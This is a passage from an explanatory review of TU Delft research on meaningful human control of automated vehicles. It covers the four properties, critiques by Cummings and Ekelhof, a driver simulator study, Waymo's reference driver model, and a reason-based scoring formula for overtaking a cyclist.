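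Property 4 supports tracing, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be more demanding than the 2018 version. They want organisations to log all relevant human decisions about design, use and policy. They also recommend a *values hierarchy*, a diagram that connects a broad value to more specific norms and then to design requirements. For the alarm, a designer might start with responsibility, derive the norm that drivers must have a fair chance to respond, and turn that norm into a minimum warning time. The hierarchy would show why the minimum exists, but researchers would have to study drivers to determine the number of seconds.

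The backward link is difficult in large organisations because many people contribute to each decision, which is known as the *problem of many hands*. Many sensors, processors and AI components may also interact to produce a single action. The paper mentions a mathematical model by Douer and Meyer that quantifies how much a person contributed to an outcome, but notes that its simplifying assumptions do not yet suit realistic settings.

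### How much is enough?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system that completely lacks one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four may not be enough.

The properties come in degrees, and the researchers argue that improving one will lead to better tracking or tracing. The paper does not test this experimentally, and its example of drivers who speed when they have steering assistance suggests that an improvement in one respect can cause harm in another. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) later examined the properties with drivers in a simulator.

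The paper also provides no metrics or thresholds. The researchers say that these depend on the system and its context, and that deciding how much of a property is enough requires "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis". This is reasonable for the moral boundary in Property 1 but less satisfying for warning times or the accuracy of driver models, which engineers can measure. AiTech had asked its applicants to quantify human control in their particular cases, and the joint paper leaves that work to individual projects.

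### Objections to the concept

Some critics doubt that meaningful human control is the right goal. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls the concept "ill-defined" and possibly a red herring in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). It could mean that a person launches a weapon from thousands of miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can abort the attack. In both cases, she argues, stress, time pressure and poor information make people prone to deadly errors.

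Cummings proposes *meaningful human certification* instead. People would certify in advance that a target is legitimate, and the weapon would have to identify and engage the target better than a human in rigorous tests. She concedes that engineers do not yet know how to test machine-learning systems for all the errors they might make.

Much of Cummings's evidence about human error supports Property 3, since people who cannot make a good decision in time lack the ability that their authority requires. Cummings would therefore let a machine take over a task if it performs better. On the TU Delft account, the machine must also respond to the relevant human reasons, and someone must be in a position to answer for it.

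Ekelhof objects that the debate ignores how armed forces work. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she writes that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She had given an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog. An F-16 pilot flies on a cloudy, rainy night to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided weapons. The pilot never sees the target and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer indicates the right time. Other people have already selected the target, estimated the civilian harm and checked the legality of the attack.

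It makes little sense to ask whether this pilot alone has meaningful control. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the organisation, and that the concept of meaningful control is useful only if it accounts for this. The four properties partly meet her objection. Property 3 covers engineers and managers as well as operators, and Property 4 would link the bombing to the people who approved the target. But the paper's discussion of the car concentrates on the driver, and the researchers do not apply the properties to a real organisation.

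The dispute over the definition has continued. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed the health literature in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* and found no robust version of the concept in it. Liu and Xu (2025) still describe it in *Human-controllable AI* as more of a "control philosophy" than an actionable theory.

### Calvert's attempt at alignment

By 2025 there were several competing ways to put the concept into practice. Calvert (2025), a traffic researcher at TU Delft, tried to bring them together in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared related concepts and derived nine principles. These include tracking and tracing, involving a broad range of stakeholders, making explicit how control is divided between human and machine, and building in redundancy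 in case part of the system fails.

The resulting framework arranges people and organisations by their distance from the technology. With a car, the driver is closest, the manufacturer and driving instructors are further away, and regulators and society are furthest. Control can improve at each distance. Drivers learn from experience, the manufacturer can update the software after a crash, and public pressure can lead to new rules. The framework accommodates Ekelhof's point about distributed control more fully than the example of the supervised car does.

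Calvert answers Cummings by treating certification as part of meaningful human control, since the person who certifies a system exerts control over it from a distance. This removes the need to choose between certification and meaningful human control, but it does not resolve the disagreement about whether superior performance is enough. It also broadens the concept, which is unlikely to satisfy someone who already finds it ill-defined.

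The author's version of Calvert's paper does not cite the four properties, although both came from TU Delft. The two approaches overlap most in tracing, where Calvert's chain of control resembles the links in Property 4. They differ more in tracking, which Calvert finds harder to capture in the framework, and the paper leaves the technical design of the AI out of scope. Calvert's framework can therefore help a carmaker identify the people whose reasons matter, but it does not explain how the car's software should represent those people. Property 2 addresses that problem partly through validated human models.

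## From properties to tests and requirements, 2024 to 2026

AiTech's work continued in the Centre for Meaningful Human Control, with Zgonnikov as a co-director. Researchers there began to measure how much control people have over particular systems, a task the properties paper had left to individual projects.

### Asking drivers

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, including Zgonnikov, used drivers' own accounts to assess whether a car responds to its driver's reasons in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They analysed existing interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which drives while a person supervises. A search program picked out passages that mentioned both a driving task, such as braking, and a feeling of safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, meaning that it had done what the driver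 wanted.

In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted. But the same was true of 13 of the 54 passages where they felt safe. One driver felt safe despite the risk of sudden braking, because a foot on the accelerator was enough to override the braking.

This measure is looser than the tracking condition, which also covers what the car would do if the driver's reasons were different. The interviewers also had not designed their questions to measure human control. Ashwin George, Suryana and colleagues, with Zgonnikov as last author, therefore wrote questions based on the four properties and asked them of drivers in a simulator. They published the results in May 2026 in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*.

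### The simulator study

Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. Each drive took under two minutes and followed a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h. The car had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. On every automated drive, the system steered along a pre-recorded path that led towards a motorcyclist, as if the sensors had missed him, and the car gave no warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

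Each participant made four drives in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steered together. In traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, a light push, and gradually resumed once the driver had stayed below that level for more than a second.

After each drive, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 10. Three were about shared representations (Property 2): whether the car understood the driver, whether the driver understood the car, and whether they were working towards the same goal. One was about sufficient control (Property 3) and one about feeling responsible (Property 4). The researchers left out the moral operational design domain (Property 1) because it was identical in both modes.

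George and colleagues made eight predictions about how the modes would differ, and four held. Under haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, needed less peak force, kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist and took over more often. The two largest differences, in reaction time and takeovers, call for some caution because the researchers had to define these measures differently in each mode. Under traded control, a takeover meant the driver had made the automation disengage, whereas under haptic shared control every new conflict between steering forces counted as one.

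They had also predicted 15 links between how people drove and how they rated the drive. Only one held: the more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood (β = −0.34, p = 0.001, where β is the slope of the relationship). Another link was significant but the opposite of what they had predicted, with drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure feeling more in control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). With 15 tests, a few low p-values can arise by chance. Under a standard correction for this, which requires p below about 0.003, only the first result would remain significant.

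If the reaction-time result is real, it is a problem for measuring Property 3 with a questionnaire, since a driver who reacts late has less time to prevent a crash. Drivers reacted faster in the mode where they felt more in control, which counts against complacency as an explanation. George and colleagues suggest instead that late reactions require bigger corrections, which may feel more like control.

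The result for feeling understood has a different problem. The automation followed a fixed path and could not adapt to the drivers, so it never understood them. George and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that careful tuning may be enough to create the feeling. A manufacturer could therefore raise its score by making the wheel easier to turn, without making the car more responsive to the driver's reasons.

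In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that Zgonnikov co-supervised, Suryana (2026) concludes that recorded driving behaviour can capture aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing. For tracking, the simulator results support the narrower claim that steering forces help predict whether drivers feel understood.

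Participants felt responsible in both modes, and the ratings did not differ significantly. In written comments, one participant reported feeling less responsible when the haptic wheel forced a manoeuvre, and another when traded control left nothing to do. Others cited monotonous stretches of road and light traffic. In the propositions that accompany his thesis, Suryana goes further, stating that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Comments from 24 people can't establish that this is the only way, and a constant sense of potential hazard would be an odd aim for a safety system. George and colleagues themselves warn that making drivers intervene more often may conflict with safety.

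Their design advice is more moderate. Drivers should be able to intervene smoothly and without effort. The car should communicate its intentions through the wheel, displays or sounds, and it should always be clear who has authority. The advice about effort fits the exploratory ratings, in which participants gave haptic shared control higher scores for control, cooperation, safety and trust.

George and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence for their method. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the university's student and research community. They had no pedals, and many had little experience of automated cars. Both modes were simple versions without alarms or takeover requests. The study only covered situations where the human was right and the automation was wrong, but being able to override the car easily also makes it just as easy for drivers to override it when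 it has detected something they missed.

### A model of drivers in emergencies

Zgonnikov's earlier driver models dealt mostly with ordinary decisions, such as whether to turn left. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) modelled what drivers do when another vehicle suddenly endangers them. Zgonnikov was the last author, and four of the seven authors worked at Waymo, the American driverless-car company. *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026.

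The model is based on *active inference*, a theory that people act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect or prefer and what they observe. The simulated driver repeats the following steps every 0.2 seconds:

1. The driver looks at the other vehicle. The driver cannot perceive its distance or speed directly, only how large it appears and how quickly it grows. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, so it takes a while to notice that a distant car is braking.
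2. The driver imagines how the next six seconds could unfold, using 75 slightly different versions of the other vehicle's movements. These versions favour lawful behaviour, such as staying in lane, until the other vehicle breaks the rules.
3. The driver checks the current plan against a set of preferences, which are to keep up speed, steer and brake gently, stay in lane, avoid collisions and keep a safe margin. The shortfall from the best possible score is called *surprise*.
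4. Surprise adds up over time. While the total is below a threshold, the driver keeps to the plan and extends it by one step.
5. When the total reaches the threshold, the driver makes a new plan. The model samples 100 candidates, resamples around the best ones over ten rounds, and picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*.

The fourth step is a version of evidence accumulation, the mechanism in Zgonnikov's left-turn model:

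E(t) = E(t−1) + λε(t)

E is the accumulated evidence that the plan is no longer suitable, ε is the surprise at the current step, and λ sets how quickly surprise adds up. The driver re-plans when E reaches 1.

Expected free energy, G, combines two kinds of value over the planning period:

G = −Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value)

A plan has high pragmatic value when it leads to what the driver prefers to observe, and high epistemic value when it is likely to provide information, for example by giving a better view around an obstacle.

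In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver needs 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 seconds for surprise to reach the threshold. Moving a foot to the brake takes a further 0.2 seconds, so the rear car starts to slow 1.4 seconds after the danger begins.

### How well the model fits

Schumann and colleagues tuned 13 parameters by hand, using two kinds of emergency. In the first, a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. Over 896 simulations, the model responded more slowly when the gap was longer and braked harder when the situation was more urgent, as people had in earlier studies.

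In the second, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the driver's lane at one of three angles. The researchers compared the model with 21 or 22 people per angle in a simulator at the University of Leeds. When the vehicle cut across steeply or only partly entered the lane, most people got past it. At the middle angle, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. The model's typical response times were also close to people's, although it steered at least half a second too late when the vehicle only partly entered the lane.

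The third emergency is the strongest test because the researchers did not use it to tune the model. In it, a car turned right on a red light into the driver's path. The researchers ran the model 96 times in each of two variants and compared it with 26 people per variant from a Canadian simulator study. Both people and the model usually avoided the other car when it had first stopped at the line, but often crashed when it kept moving. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

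The model's behaviour varied less than people's because every simulated driver had the same parameters. About a tenth of the people in the harder Canadian variant crashed without reacting noticeably, perhaps because they were distracted. The model does not represent distraction, and it assumes that the other vehicle will not respond to the driver's actions. That assumption may be acceptable in a sudden emergency, but it means the model cannot represent the mutual adjustment that Zgonnikov had studied with nudges.

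Schumann and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Without evidence accumulation, the simulated driver reacted much too quickly in all three emergencies. Without uncertainty about the other vehicle, it avoided every crash in the second and third emergencies, so it was safer than human drivers and represented them less accurately. Removing epistemic value made almost no difference, and the researchers concede that the model without it would resemble an established engineering method for planning under uncertainty. They keep epistemic value because it matters when something blocks the driver's view. The model's good fit therefore supports evidence accumulation and uncertain prediction more strongly than it supports active inference as a theory of the mind.

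### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD (Reference Driver) and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. The company compares it to a crash-test dummy for behaviour. An earlier Waymo model estimated when a person would react to a threat. ReD also simulates what the person would do. It needs no human annotation, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios.

In IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026), Zgonnikov claims that the model can help establish whether automated cars are safer than human drivers and makes it possible "to formulate clear and measurable requirements for manufacturers". One such requirement might be that a car avoid at least as many collisions as the reference driver in a fixed set of emergencies.

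Waymo has an interest in this result, because it would benefit from a standard that it had helped to develop and that its cars could meet. It is working with regulators and the standards organisation SAE to build agreement on the use of reference models. It has published the research code, so other researchers can check the model, but the licence excludes commercial use.

Regulators would also have to decide whether the reference driver is good enough, because a model of what drivers do cannot by itself determine what a regulator should demand. Waymo describes the reference driver as "careful and competent", but Schumann and colleagues tuned it to behave like the people in the experiments, including their mistakes. At the middle angle, a car that crashed in half its encounters with the oncoming vehicle would easily beat it. The people in the experiments weren't necessarily careless. The researchers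 point out that an early swerve looks right only in hindsight, since the oncoming vehicle might have returned to its own lane.

Even a stricter benchmark would cover only part of meaningful human control. It could help with tracking, because almost everyone on the road has reason to want a crash avoided, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had left open how reliably a system must respond to such reasons. It would not establish tracing, because a car could outperform the reference driver even if nobody at the manufacturer understood its limits or accepted responsibility for them. In this respect the benchmark is closer to Cummings's proposal to certify machines by their performance.

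The reference driver is also used to examine the car from outside, whereas the human models in Property 2 would help the car to represent the people around it.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, including Zgonnikov, identify another gap. United Nations guidelines already use models of "competent and careful" drivers to assess automated cars in emergencies, which the researchers call ethically straightforward because everyone benefits if the car avoids the crash. Such benchmarks do not address situations in which people want different things.

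### Overtaking a cyclist

Suryana's main example of such a situation is a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The opposite lane is empty, but crossing the line is illegal. The passenger wants to get to work, and the cyclist may not enjoy having a car close behind.

For the 2025 paper, 18 experts from universities and industry watched a video of this situation and discussed what the car should consider. The researchers derived 13 categories of reasons from the full interviews. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rules. The researchers' framework would let a car break a rule if following it would undermine important values and the exception was properly justified.

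In the thesis, Suryana adds a layer to the car's software that evaluates possible paths against people's reasons. It works alongside the existing planning software, so engineers need not design a new controller. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, again with Zgonnikov as a co-author, explain the scoring. When the score of the car's current behaviour falls below 0.7, the system generates alternative paths and the layer scores each one:

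S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F measures, from 0 to 1, how well a path satisfies one person's reasons, averaged over the whole manoeuvre. F₁ is for a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane. F₂ is for the driver, who becomes less satisfied the longer the car is stuck. F₃ is for the cyclist, who wants enough space and does not want a car behind them for long. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and determine how much each person counts. B is a balance factor, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is zero.

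The table shows how this works with invented scores for three paths. The last three columns leave out B.

| Path | Law (F₁) | Driver (F₂) | Cyclist (F₃) | Equal weights | Cyclist 60%, others 20% | Law 80%, others 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake closely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.80** | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Overtake widely | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.77 | **0.78** | 0.65 |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | **0.88** |

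The researchers' simulations produced the same pattern. With equal weights, the closest overtake scored highest and staying behind lowest. A wide overtake scored highest when the cyclist had the most weight, and staying behind did when the policymaker had the most weight. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

With equal weights, the scoring formula favours the overtake that leaves the cyclist the least room. This result is uncomfortable and fits poorly with the interviews, in which experts put safety first. A weighted sum cannot guarantee that priority, because a large enough gain in the driver's time can outweigh a loss of space for the cyclist. A minimum passing distance would prevent this, but the formula does not include one.

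The balance factor does not solve the problem either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same amount and cannot change which path is chosen. It can discourage designers from choosing lopsided weights, but if they choose them anyway, the cyclist is still unprotected.

The scores also depend on the shapes of the curves. Suryana and colleagues used the same constant, 0.2, for all of them. With that value, a car one metre beyond the permitted position would still score about 0.82 for obeying the law. They acknowledge that a police officer might regard crossing the line as simply illegal, which would mean a score of 0. They cite studies of impatient drivers and uncomfortable cyclists to support the general form of the other curves, but leave it to future studies to test whether people feel that the car is tracking their reasons.

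Suryana and colleagues do not endorse breaking the law. They suggest that regulators could use the scores when deciding whether to approve a car for sale, without needing its source code. They do not say which weights are right, so a regulator would first have to decide how to weigh a passenger's time against a cyclist's space.
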